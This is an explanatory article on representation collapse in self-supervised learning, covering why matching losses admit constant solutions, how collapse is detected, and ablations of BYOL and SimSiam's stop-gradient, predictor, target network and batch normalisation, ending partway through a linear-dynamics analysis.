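# Representation collapse when a network learns from its own outputs

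## What is representation collapse, and why does learning from one's own outputs invite it?

Representation collapse is a training failure in which a neural network maps every input to the same vector, or to vectors that hardly differ. If a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bridge get the same vector, no later stage of processing can tell them apart. Collapse is a constant risk in self-supervised learning, which trains networks on targets derived from the data instead of on human labels. In several successful self-supervised methods, the target is an output of the network being trained, or of a recent copy of it. The network can match such a target perfectly by ignoring its input and always producing the same output. In practice, these methods mostly learn useful representations anyway, and researchers still disagree about why.

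Representation collapse differs from two failures with similar names. In mode collapse, a generator, such as the image-producing half of a generative adversarial network, produces only a few of the kinds of sample in its training data. In model collapse, generative models lose the rarer parts of a distribution when developers train each generation on synthetic data from earlier models.

### Two views of one input

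An encoder is a network $f_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, that turns an input $x$ into a vector $f_\theta(x)$, called the input's representation or embedding. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) divides self-supervised learning into two steps, which are creating a target for each input and then training the network to predict it with ordinary supervised learning. Some methods rotate a picture by a multiple of 90 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. Others blank out patches and train it to predict the missing pixels. These targets do not change when the network's weights change.

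Methods prone to collapse instead train an encoder to give similar representations to two views of the same image, where a view is an altered or partial version of an input. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, made views by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two crops of one dog should receive similar representations because both show the dog, and the encoder can discard whatever the alterations changed. The same encoder, with the same weights, processes both views, an arrangement called a Siamese network. Older Siamese networks verified signatures and faces. Chen and He (2020) point out in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* that those networks compared different images, and human supervision determined which should match. The simplest self-supervised version trains only on matching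 pairs.

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, write the plain matching loss as the average squared distance between the representations of two views:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T_1,\,T_2}\,\big\| f_\theta(T_1(x)) - f_\theta(T_2(x)) \big\|^2$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are random alterations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and alterations.

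### A constant output is a perfect answer

A squared distance is never negative, so the loss cannot fall below zero. If the encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every input, each term becomes $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$ and the loss reaches its global minimum. This holds for any data, any alterations and any choice of $c$. A network can easily reach this solution by setting its last layer's weights to zero and its bias to $c$.

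Take four inputs, A to D, with two views each and embeddings in two dimensions.

| Input | First view | Second view | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 1) | (0.9, 1) | 0.04 |
| B | (1.1, −1) | (0.9, −1) | 0.04 |
| C | (−1.1, 1) | (−0.9, 1) | 0.04 |
| D | (−1.1, −1) | (−0.9, −1) | 0.04 |

This encoder is good because it puts the four inputs near the corners of a square, far from one another, and the two views of each input almost coincide. Its loss is 0.04. An encoder that sends all eight views to (0.3, 0.5) is useless, yet it scores better on the objective, with a loss of 0. If the good encoder put both views of each input exactly on its corner, the two losses would be equal.

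Gradient descent can also move easily toward collapse by shrinking every embedding. Multiplying every embedding in the table by a factor $a$ changes the loss to $0.04a^2$, so halving the scale cuts it to 0.01. In general, the slope of the loss with respect to $a$, at $a = 1$, is twice the loss, so shrinking the embeddings reduces the loss as long as any disagreement remains. Many methods prevent this by scaling each vector to unit length and maximising the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. But a constant encoder still gets a cosine of exactly 1, the best possible value. A collapsed network also tends to stay collapsed, because the gradient is proportional to the difference between the two embeddings. Hua and colleagues note that almost no gradient flows back through the network at the collapsed point.

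One can read the matching loss as a prediction problem in which the first view's representation is the guess and the second view's is the target. If the target were a human label, the network could lower the loss only by guessing better. Because the network produces the target itself, it can also lower the loss by making the target easier to guess, and the easiest target is a constant. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) observes that targets from a frozen, randomly initialised network remove this option, although the resulting representations are not very good.

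More elaborate objectives still allow the constant solution. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of one part of an input, such as a masked region, from that of another part. It typically adds a predictor, a small network that predicts the target from the visible part's representation, and a stop-gradient, which blocks gradients from flowing through the target. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that a loss combining view agreement with JEPA prediction still has the constant encoder as a global minimiser. The predictor only has to learn to output $c$ as well, which the stop-gradient does not prevent.

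The theorem concerns which solutions the loss permits, and training may not reach them. The paper's experiment leaves unclear whether it does. The text describes the run with these two losses and no safeguard as collapsed to a low rank, but the results table gives that run an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions are in use) of 164.5, among the highest of the ten configurations.

### Complete and dimensional collapse

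So far, collapse has meant complete collapse, where $f(x) = c$ for every $x$. In dimensional collapse, which is milder, the representations still vary, but only within a few of the available dimensions.

Suppose an encoder sends A to (3, 3), B to (1, 1), C to (−1, −1) and D to (−3, −3), and maps both views of each input to the same point. The loss is again zero, and all four inputs remain distinct. But the second coordinate repeats the first, so the points lie on a line. This makes the embeddings less useful. B lies between A and C, so no linear rule can separate B from the other three inputs. If the inputs were at the corners of a square, a straight line could separate any one of them from the rest.

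Hua and colleagues produced both kinds of collapse in a real network. They trained an image encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with the plain matching loss. They added a projector, a small network that many methods use only during training, and gave it just two outputs so that they could plot them. All the points fell on a single spot. They then standardised each output to unit variance across the batch, which makes a single spot impossible, and the points spread out along a straight line. When they also removed the correlation between the two outputs, the points filled the plane. A simple classifier's accuracy on the encoder's features rose with each step, from 28.56% to 69.52% to 72.45%.

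Dimensional collapse may not always be a fault. *iQRL* (2024), which presents a reinforcement learning method, points out that people often build representations precisely to describe an input in fewer dimensions. If the inputs differ in only three respects, three dimensions may be enough. It also matters where collapse is measured. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that methods show varying degrees of dimensional collapse in the projector's output but none in the representation that feeds into it, which is the part users keep.

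Training seldom produces an exactly constant representation, whose covariance matrix would have rank zero. *SADL* (2026) reports that training more often leaves the variance concentrated in a few directions, or the scale close to zero, so diagnosing collapse is a matter of degree.

### How researchers detect collapse

The check that takes the least computation is the per-channel standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of each embedding coordinate over many inputs, averaged over coordinates. A constant encoder gives 0. Chen and He first scale every vector to unit length, which gives a reference value for healthy runs. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1, so if the vectors scatter evenly around the origin, each coordinate has a mean square of $1/d$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 2,048 channels in their network, that is about 0.022. The check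 detects complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. For example, without rescaling, the four points on the line have a standard deviation of 2.24 in each channel, more than the 1.0 of the four corners of the square.

Effective rank fills that gap. One stacks $N$ embeddings as the rows of a matrix, subtracts the mean row, and computes the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the data extend along each independent direction. Then

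$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The exponent is the entropy of the shares $p_k$. Equal shares over $m$ directions give an effective rank of $m$, and a single dominant direction gives a value near 1. The effective rank is 2 for the corners of the square and 1 for the line. A rectangle with corners (±3, ±1) falls in between. Its singular values are 6 and 2, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.562, and the effective rank is 1.75.

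*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) computes effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead of the singular values. The eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so the same rectangle has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.38. The formula doesn't give a useful value at complete collapse. If the mean is subtracted, every singular value is zero and the shares are undefined. If it isn't, a constant embedding scores 1, the same as a line. Effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of scale.

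In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) tested the measure, without the centring step, on 110 models from five methods. Within a method, a higher rank generally went with better accuracy on later tasks, but they call high rank only a necessary condition and advise against using it to compare different methods. The ablation by Giakoumoglou and colleagues shows why, since two training objectives with a tenfold difference in effective rank led to nearly the same classifier accuracy. A contrastive loss alone gave a rank of 166.0 and an accuracy of 41.8%, while masked prediction alone gave 15.9 and 42.1%.

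Two further diagnostics directly measure how useful the representations are. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of test images whose label matches the most common label among the closest training representations. It needs no extra training, so Chen and He could use it to monitor runs in progress. Linear evaluation freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its representations with human labels, and reports accuracy on new images. Both need labels that the encoder never sees. Both can also mislead about why a run failed. Chen and He warn that chance-level accuracy does not prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverged would score the same.

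A low training loss is no evidence of health, because collapse is one way of getting it. Hua and colleagues repeated their experiment with 128 projector outputs:

| Treatment of the projector's output | Training loss | Standard deviation | Correlation between channels | Linear evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 35.44% |
| Unit variance | 7.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 70.85% |
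| Unit variance, no correlation | 39.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84.41% |

The run with the highest loss learned the best representation. Its loss is high partly because of scale. If the two views had nothing in common, 128 uncorrelated channels of unit variance would give a loss of 256, so 39.04 reflects considerable agreement. The collapsed run's accuracy is still above the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the classifier uses the encoder's features from before the projector, where some variation survived.

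*LeJEPA* (2025) reports an exception to this warning, a training loss that has a nearly 99% correlation with later accuracy after a simple rescaling. The loss explicitly penalizes collapsed embeddings, so a constant encoder cannot score well on it.

### Contrastive learning, the earlier answer

Before 2020 the usual protection was to give the network pairs that should not match. Contrastive learning turns agreement into a test of recognition: given one view of an image, pick out the other view of the same image from a line-up that also contains views of different images, the negatives. In Chen and colleagues' version, SimCLR, a batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views, and the loss for a matching pair $(i, j)$ is

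$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the projected embedding of view $i$, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. For the four inputs above there are eight views and seven candidates. A constant encoder makes all seven look identical, so the fraction is 1/7 and the loss is log 7, about 1.95, at any temperature. Exact corners of a square, with $\tau = 0.5$, give about 0.46. The constant solution is no longer a minimum.

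Negatives do not prevent every kind of collapse. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that some of the 128 singular values of the embedding covariance had dropped to zero. They trace this to two causes in simplified linear networks. When the alterations vary a feature more than the data do, the weights for that feature shrink towards zero. Even when the alterations are mild, networks with more than one layer tend towards low-rank solutions, because their small singular values grow much more slowly than the large ones.

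The larger complaint about contrastive methods was that they usually need many negatives, the non-matching images from which the network must pick out the match, to make the task hard enough to teach it anything. Chen and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 images, which supply 16,382 negatives for each matching pair. Grill and colleagues list two alternatives to large batches, storing old representations and searching for difficult negatives, and add that contrastive methods depend heavily on how the images are altered. They tested whether negatives were necessary at all. Their method, BYOL, and Chen and He's SimSiam, which followed within months, train only on matching pairs, so a network that produces the same output for every image again achieves the lowest possible loss.

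## Which parts of BYOL and SimSiam are needed to prevent collapse?

BYOL began with an experiment in which the targets could not collapse because they came from a frozen network. Grill and colleagues gave this image network random weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs. In linear evaluation on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, the frozen network's features reached 1.4% and the second network's reached 18.8%. A network can therefore learn much better features than those of the network that supplied its targets.

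This result suggested repeating the procedure, with each improved network supplying the targets for the next. BYOL does this continuously, using a target network that slowly follows the online network instead of a series of frozen networks. This makes collapse possible again, because the targets now depend on the network being trained.

### One training step of BYOL

The online network has three parts: an encoder $f_\theta$, a projector $g_\theta$ and a predictor $q_\theta$. The target network has an encoder and a projector of the same design, with its own weights $\xi$, and no predictor. One step runs as follows:

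1. Make two views, $v$ and $v'$, of each image in the batch.
2. Pass $v$ through the online network. The encoder outputs 2,048 numbers, the projector reduces them to a projection $z_\theta$ of 256 numbers, and the predictor turns that into a guess, $q_\theta(z_\theta)$.
3. Pass $v'$ through the target network to get the target, $z'_\xi$.
4. Scale the guess and the target to unit length and take the squared distance between them, which equals $2 - 2\cos\big(q_\theta(z_\theta),\, z'_\xi\big)$.
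5. Swap the two views, repeat, and add the two losses.
6. Update $\theta$ by gradient descent. The gradient flows back through the online predictor, projector and encoder, and the stop-gradient keeps it out of the target network.
7. Update the target network by the moving average $\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$.

The decay rate $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 by the end of training. At 0.996, the share of the old weights in the target network halves about every 173 steps, which is roughly half a pass through the training images at BYOL's batch size of 4,096.

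BYOL differs from ordinary minimisation in step 7. The loss would fall if the target network drifted towards a constant output, but the moving average pulls the target's weights $\xi$ towards $\theta$ whether or not that lowers the loss. After training, users keep only the encoder. With ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy after 1,000 epochs, compared with 76.5% for a baseline with the same architecture trained on labels.

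### One training step of SimSiam

Chen and He removed the second set of weights. In SimSiam, one network $f$ (an encoder plus a projector) processes both views, giving $z_1$ and $z_2$. A predictor $h$ turns these into the guesses $p_1 = h(z_1)$ and $p_2 = h(z_2)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{D}\big(p_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{D}\big(p_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

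where $\mathcal{D}$ is the negative cosine similarity, so the minimum is −1, and sg is the stop-gradient. In the first term, the gradient passes through $p_1$ and the predictor into $f$ along the path of the first view, while $z_2$ counts as a constant. In the second term the roles swap. The encoder thus receives gradient from both views, but always through the predictor and never through a target. One gradient step then updates $f$ and $h$ together.

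The targets still change after every step, because the weights being trained also produce them. SimSiam is in effect BYOL with $\tau = 0$ and several smaller differences in architecture and optimiser.

### The stop-gradient and the predictor fail separately

Both papers tested their methods by ablation, removing or changing one component and training again. Chen and He trained SimSiam for 100 epochs with and without the stop-gradient, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it. In the failed run, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and the per-channel standard deviation fell to zero, which indicates complete collapse. That run still had the predictor, normalisation layers and unit-length scaling, so none of these prevents collapse without the stop-gradient.

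The stop-gradient does not prevent it without the predictor either. When Chen and He removed the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. A short calculation with squared distances shows why. The plain loss $\|z_1 - z_2\|^2$ has gradients $2(z_1 - z_2)$ with respect to $z_1$ and $2(z_2 - z_1)$ with respect to $z_2$. With stop-gradients and no predictor, the symmetric loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z_1 - \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_2 - \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\|^2$$

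and its gradients are $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_2 - z_1$. They point in the same directions at half the size, so the stop-gradient amounts to a lower learning rate. The argument covers only the symmetric loss, but Chen and He found that a one-sided version also failed without a predictor and worked with one.

The predictor also has to adapt. When Chen and He froze it at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5%. They do not count this as collapse, because the loss stayed high and training never converged. Keeping the predictor's learning rate constant while the encoder's decayed raised accuracy slightly, to 68.1%. They suggest that the predictor needs to adapt to the latest representations.

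BYOL's predictor can be simple. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Run Away from Your Teacher*, trained BYOL on CIFAR-10. Without a predictor, its accuracy was 20.92%, well below the 42.74% of their untrained baseline, so collapse had destroyed information that even random weights preserve. With a single linear layer as predictor, accuracy was 67.64%, about as good as with the usual two-layer network.

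Shi and colleagues also initialized the linear predictor as the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, so BYOL started out equivalent to BYOL without a predictor. The loss fell quickly towards zero and the representations bunched together for 10 to 20 epochs, but then they spread out again and training proceeded normally. A trainable predictor can therefore reverse the early stages of collapse, at least in this setting.

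BYOL's predictor does not have to be trained by gradient descent. *The Edge of Orthogonality* (2023) replaced it with four versions computed directly by matrix multiplication. On ImageNet, these outperformed a linear predictor trained by gradient descent.

Chen and He found one way to drop the predictor. They stored a running average of each image's representation over successive random views and used it as the target. This version reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for plain SimSiam without a predictor. They had designed the test around their hypothesis that SimSiam alternates between two optimisation problems, in which the predictor estimates an average over views. Whether or not that hypothesis is correct, the result means that the predictor can be replaced, with some loss of accuracy.

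### A slow target network helps, but a fast predictor can replace it

Grill and colleagues varied the decay rate in runs of 300 epochs. The middle column below shows how many steps it takes for the share of the old weights to halve at the starting rate.

| Starting $\tau$ | Steps to halve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (target never changes) | never | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 69.8% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 72.5% |
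| 0.9 | 7 | 68.4% |
| 0 (target copies the online network) | at once | 0.3% |

The exact speed matters little over a hundredfold range, but with no delay at all BYOL fails. A second set of runs separated the delay from the stop-gradient, since a target network normally brings both:

| Source of the targets | With predictor | Without predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Slow target network | 72.5% | 0.2% |
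| Online network, with stop-gradient | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Online network, gradient flows through | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Only one of the six combinations works without negatives in the loss. When Grill and colleagues added negatives, all six scored between 69% and 71%. These components are therefore needed only when the loss does not penalise a constant output.

The middle row is essentially SimSiam's design, which failed in this test. The failure looks unstable, because for what appears to be the same configuration the BYOL paper reports accuracies of 0.3% in one table, 5.5% in two others, and 3.2%, with a spread of 2.9 points, in a fourth. Small changes also prevent the failure. Without delaying the targets, Grill and colleagues raised only the predictor's learning rate. Doubling it brought accuracy to 62.8%, and multiplying it by ten brought accuracy to 66.6%. When they multiplied the projector's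 learning rate by ten as well, accuracy fell to 8.3%, so the result depends on how fast the predictor learns relative to the layers that feed it.

They also removed the slow target network and solved for the best linear predictor on each batch by least squares, which gave 52.5% accuracy. They infer from these runs that the slow target network may help partly by keeping the predictor close to optimal, because the predictor has time to catch up when its targets move slowly. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), who analyse a linear model of these methods in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, question whether the predictor must always be optimal, pointing out that performance dropped in Chen and He's experiments when the predictor received too many updates.

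SimSiam works without a delay or a faster predictor, and the two papers do not establish why. Chen and He's ablations make two of its differences from BYOL unlikely causes. SimSiam still reached 64.0% with BYOL's batch size of 4,096, and 67.4% without the normalisation layer at the projector's output, which BYOL lacks. The remaining differences include the optimiser, the amount of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the shape of the predictor, whose middle layer is narrow in SimSiam and wide in BYOL. Grill and colleagues report that BYOL's training can become unstable without weight decay.

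### The dispute over batch normalisation

Two months after BYOL appeared, Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht proposed that its batch normalisation layers implicitly provided the negative examples it was thought to do without. Their blog post for the AI company Imbue, *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), reported that BYOL often did no better than random without batch normalisation.

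For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean over all the images in a batch and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a channel has the values 5.1, 4.9, 5.1 and 4.9 for four images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the layer outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1. This enlarges small differences between images. Each image's output also depends on the other images in the batch, and gradients flow between images through the shared mean and standard deviation. On this hypothesis, BYOL avoids collapse because the layer implicitly compares each image with the rest of the batch, much as a contrastive loss does.

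*BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues, 2020), a reply two months later from several of the BYOL team, first confirmed the basic observation. When every batch normalisation layer was removed, BYOL's accuracy fell to 0.1%. BYOL also scored 0.1% with layer normalisation throughout, which uses the values of one image at a time, while SimCLR, which has explicit negatives, scored 68.0%. These first results fitted the hidden-contrast hypothesis.

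"BYOL works even without batch statistics" then tested a different explanation, that batch normalisation makes up for badly scaled starting weights. A poor start could both slow BYOL's learning and give it poor targets. Before training, the paper ran one batch through the network, measured what each batch normalisation layer would have done, and built that scaling into the starting values of ordinary trainable parameters. It then removed the layers, so no calculation in the network compared one image with another during training. BYOL still reached 65.7% accuracy after 1,000 epochs.

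This was almost nine points below the original 74.3%, and hidden contrast might still have explained the gap. Richemond and colleagues trained BYOL with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within a single image, and weight standardisation, which rescales the weights themselves. Neither technique uses statistics from the batch, yet BYOL reached 73.9%.

The reply refutes the claim that BYOL needs batch statistics, but does not show that batch normalisation has no contrastive effect when it is present. The 73.9% run also used a different learning rate, weight decay and decay rate for the target network, so the 0.4-point difference is only a rough guide to how much such an effect could contribute. Fetterman and Albrecht saw collapse when they removed batch normalisation from the projector and predictor, whereas Richemond and colleagues got 72.1% with it in the encoder alone.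 Richemond and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser may explain the difference.

SimSiam gives similar results. When Chen and He removed batch normalisation from the projector and predictor, accuracy fell to 34.6%, but the model did not collapse. They attributed the drop to harder optimisation. The encoder still had batch normalisation, so this run alone could not rule out that it was implicitly contrasting the examples in each batch.

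### SimSiam partly collapses in small networks

All the SimSiam results so far used a ResNet-50 encoder. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) trained SimSiam on ImageNet with smaller encoders. Accuracy fell from 68.1% with ResNet-50 to 30.0% with ResNet-18 and 16.8% with ResNet-34. All three models had the stop-gradient and predictor.

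The cause was dimensional collapse. ResNet-18 represents an image with 512 numbers. About 80 of the 512 singular values had fallen to practically zero, and some 300 clearly shrank as the training set grew. Chen and He's standard-deviation check would not detect this collapse.

Li and colleagues propose that collapse depends on the size of the network relative to the complexity of its data. To test this, they trained the two smaller networks on subsets of ImageNet for the same number of steps. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked with 5% of the images for ResNet-18 and 10% for ResNet-34, then fell as the subsets grew. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain the decline, because the loss was almost the same on new images as on training images for all but the smallest subsets.

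An encoder's width seems to matter more than its number of weights. The failing encoders all had 512 outputs, while the successful ones had 2,048. ResNet-34 has nearly twice as many weights as ResNet-18 and did worse. A 50-layer network of the same narrow kind had 31.9 million weights and reached 17.5%, while a wider 26-layer network with half as many reached 61.7%. Li and colleagues kept the training settings that suited ResNet-50, and better settings for the small networks might have improved their results.

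BYOL with ResNet-18 reached about 47.5%, and its singular values did not collapse. Li and colleagues conclude that the slow target network, which seemed optional with ResNet-50, prevents collapse in smaller networks. Using it requires storing a second set of weights and running more forward passes during training.

Changing the order of the data also helped. Li and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on one chunk at a time, discarding each after use. In a hybrid version, they switched to ordinary training after 40 chunks.

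| Encoder | Ordinary SimSiam | Chunks in turn | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.0% | 44.5% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 16.8% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.1% | 55.9% | 67.6% |

The loss function and architecture were the same in every column, so whether SimSiam collapses depends on the course of training as well as on its components. Li and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the chunks help.

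Across 22 of the small models, the training loss alone explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy, and a measure of dimensional collapse alone explained 21%. A linear formula using both explained 95%.

### Choosing where to stop the gradient

SimSiam and BYOL apply the stop-gradient to each view in turn. In *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025; presented at NeurIPS 2023), Lee and Lee instead choose which side to apply it to based on where the representations lie.

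Guided stop-gradient pairs each image with another from the batch. Two views of each image give four projections, and the method finds the closest two from different images. It applies the predictor to those two and the stop-gradient to the other two. Ignoring the predictor, suppose the projections are one-dimensional, with image A's at 1 and 4 and image B's at 5 and 9. The closest pair across images is 4 and 5, so the method moves 4 towards 1 and 5 towards 9, which separates the images. Applying the stop-gradient to 4 and 5 instead would move 1 towards 4 and 9 towards 5, bringing the images closer together.

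On ImageNet, the guided version raised SimSiam's accuracy from 67.9% to 69.4% and BYOL's from 69.9% to 71.1%. Choosing the side at random made little difference to the original methods. When Lee and Lee made the opposite choice on CIFAR-10, SimSiam collapsed, with accuracy falling to the chance level of 10%, but BYOL did not. In their set-up, the two methods differed only in BYOL's slow target network, so this result is better evidence than the ResNet-18 comparison that such a network can prevent collapse.

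When they then removed the predictor, the original SimSiam and BYOL collapsed to chance accuracy on both datasets. The guided versions did not collapse, but they were less accurate than with a predictor. This result does not show that methods that learn from matching pairs alone can do without a predictor, because guided stop-gradient also compares different images, as the paper's title indicates. It uses a second image to decide which way to move the first. The loss has no term that pushes images apart, but this selection rule has a similar effect.

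### Which parts are necessary

The stop-gradient has the most consistent evidence that it is needed. In both methods, runs without negatives collapsed or fell to about chance accuracy when gradient could flow into the target. The BYOL runs with added negatives did not need a stop-gradient, because their loss already penalises collapse.

Stop-gradient needs another mechanism alongside it to prevent collapse. In the standard methods, that mechanism is a predictor that keeps adapting. The predictor can be linear, and its weights can be calculated directly instead of trained. Averaging each image's targets over many views can replace the predictor, and so can a rule that compares images, but both lowered accuracy.

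The slow target network is necessary only in some settings. BYOL's standard configuration fails without it, but mostly recovers if the predictor learns faster. SimSiam does well without a slow target network when its encoder is wide. When the encoder is narrow and the dataset is large, SimSiam's representation loses many of its dimensions, and adding a slow target network is one of two known remedies. Batch normalisation is not necessary if other methods keep the network well scaled from the start.

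Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional image networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also tried SimSiam with vision transformers, a different type of image network, and reported only negative results.

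## How can a stop-gradient and a predictor keep the constant solution from winning?

The ablations identify the parts that BYOL and SimSiam need, but they do not explain why gradient descent doesn't make the output constant, even though that could lower the loss. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli explained this for a network simple enough to analyse by hand. Its encoder, predictor and target network are each a single matrix, with no biases or nonlinear layers.

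### Three update equations

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two views of an input. The encoder is a matrix $W$, so the first view's representation is $Wx_1$. The predictor $W_p$ turns this into a guess, and the target network $W_a$ supplies the target, $W_ax_2$. The loss is half the average squared distance between them:

$$J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_pWx_1 - \mathrm{sg}(W_ax_2)\big\|^2$$

Two views of one input share a part with correlation matrix $X$, and the alterations to each view add covariance $X'$. The product of a view with itself contains both, so $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_1^\top] = X + X'$. The alterations to the two views are independent and average out in the product of one view with the other, so $\mathbb{E}[x_2x_1^\top] = X$.

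To get the gradients, multiply the prediction error, $W_ax_2 - W_pWx_1$, by $x_1^\top$ and take the average. This gives the matrix

$$G = W_aX - W_pW(X+X')$$

and the three update equations are

$$\dot W_p = \alpha_p\,GW^\top - \eta W_p$$
$$\dot W = W_p^\top G - \eta W$$
$$\dot W_a = \beta\,(W - W_a)$$

The dot means the rate of change during training, in the limit of large batches and small steps. In the first equation, $G$ is multiplied by $W^\top$ because the predictor's input is $Wx_1$. In the second, the error passes back through the predictor before reaching the encoder. Here $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, $\eta$ is the strength of weight decay, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the target network follows the encoder.

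The stop-gradient treats $W_a$ as a constant, so the encoder's equation has no term for how the encoder's weights affect the target. The equations for SimSiam come from setting $W_a = W$ after taking the gradient and dropping the third equation.

### What happens when one part is missing

A network with one weight in each matrix shows why the stop-gradient matters. Let the encoder be a number $w$ and the predictor a number $p$, and let the shared variation have variance 1 and the alterations variance $\sigma^2$. If gradient also flows through the target, the loss is

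$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,(pwx_1 - wx_2)^2 = \tfrac12\,w^2\big[(p-1)^2 + \sigma^2(p^2+1)\big]$$

The bracket is positive for every $p$ as long as the alterations change anything. Shrinking $w$ therefore lowers the loss whatever the predictor does, and gradient descent takes $w$ to zero.

The theorem for full matrices has the same form. Without the stop-gradient, and with $W_a = W$, the encoder's weights, stacked into one long vector, follow

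$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{vec}(W) = -H\,\mathrm{vec}(W)$$
$$H = X\otimes(W_p-I)^\top(W_p-I) + X'\otimes(W_p^\top W_p+I) + \eta I$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds one large matrix from two smaller ones. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ never falls below some $\lambda_0 > 0$, the weights shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$ and $W$ goes to zero.

Any positive weight decay meets the eigenvalue condition, because it adds $\eta$ to every eigenvalue of $H$. Without weight decay, the condition still holds if the alterations disturb every direction of the input. If they leave some direction untouched and the predictor passes it through unchanged, the two views already agree in that direction, so nothing pushes the encoder to discard it. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves the result again without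 stating an eigenvalue condition, though the exponential bound in its proof also relies on positive weight decay.

Removing the predictor leads to the same end even with the stop-gradient in place. Setting $W_p = I$ and $W_a = W$ gives $G = WX - W(X+X') = -WX'$, and so

$$\dot W = -W(X'+\eta I)$$

The shared variation has cancelled, and every remaining term shrinks the encoder. A slow target network does not help either. Tian and colleagues show that when the alterations add noise in every direction and there is no predictor, the zero solution is stable and is the only one. This agrees with the BYOL ablations.

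With both parts in place, the one-weight version of SimSiam follows

$$\dot w = pw\,\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big] - \eta w$$

If we ignore weight decay, the encoder now grows whenever $p$ is between 0 and $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. That upper limit is the best multiplier for predicting one noisy view from another. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, half of a view's variance is noise, so the best guess for the second view is half the first.

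Suppose $p = 0.3$, so the guesses are too small. The stop-gradient rules out shrinking the targets, so the gradient increases $w$ to make the guesses larger. But $w$ also produces the targets, so they grow too, and the guesses are still too small at the next step. $w$ keeps growing until $p$, which is also rising, gets close to 0.5. Without a predictor, $p$ is fixed at 1, so the guesses are always too large and each step shrinks the encoder.

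### The predictor and the representation come to share eigenvectors

A real representation has many dimensions, which the predictor can mix. The analysis therefore tracks $F = WXW^\top$, the correlation matrix of the representations averaged over alterations. Its eigenvectors are the independent directions in which the representations vary, and each eigenvalue measures how much they vary in that direction.

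Tian and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the data and the alterations are isotropic (equally variable in every direction), so $X = I$ and $X' = \sigma^2I$. The second is that the target network is always a multiple of the encoder, $W_a = rW$, where the target ratio $r$ is 1 for SimSiam and can be lower for BYOL. The third is that the predictor is a symmetric matrix.

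If $F$ stood still, the predictor would settle at

$$W_p = rF\,\Big[(1+\sigma^2)F + \frac{\eta}{\alpha_p}I\Big]^{-1}$$

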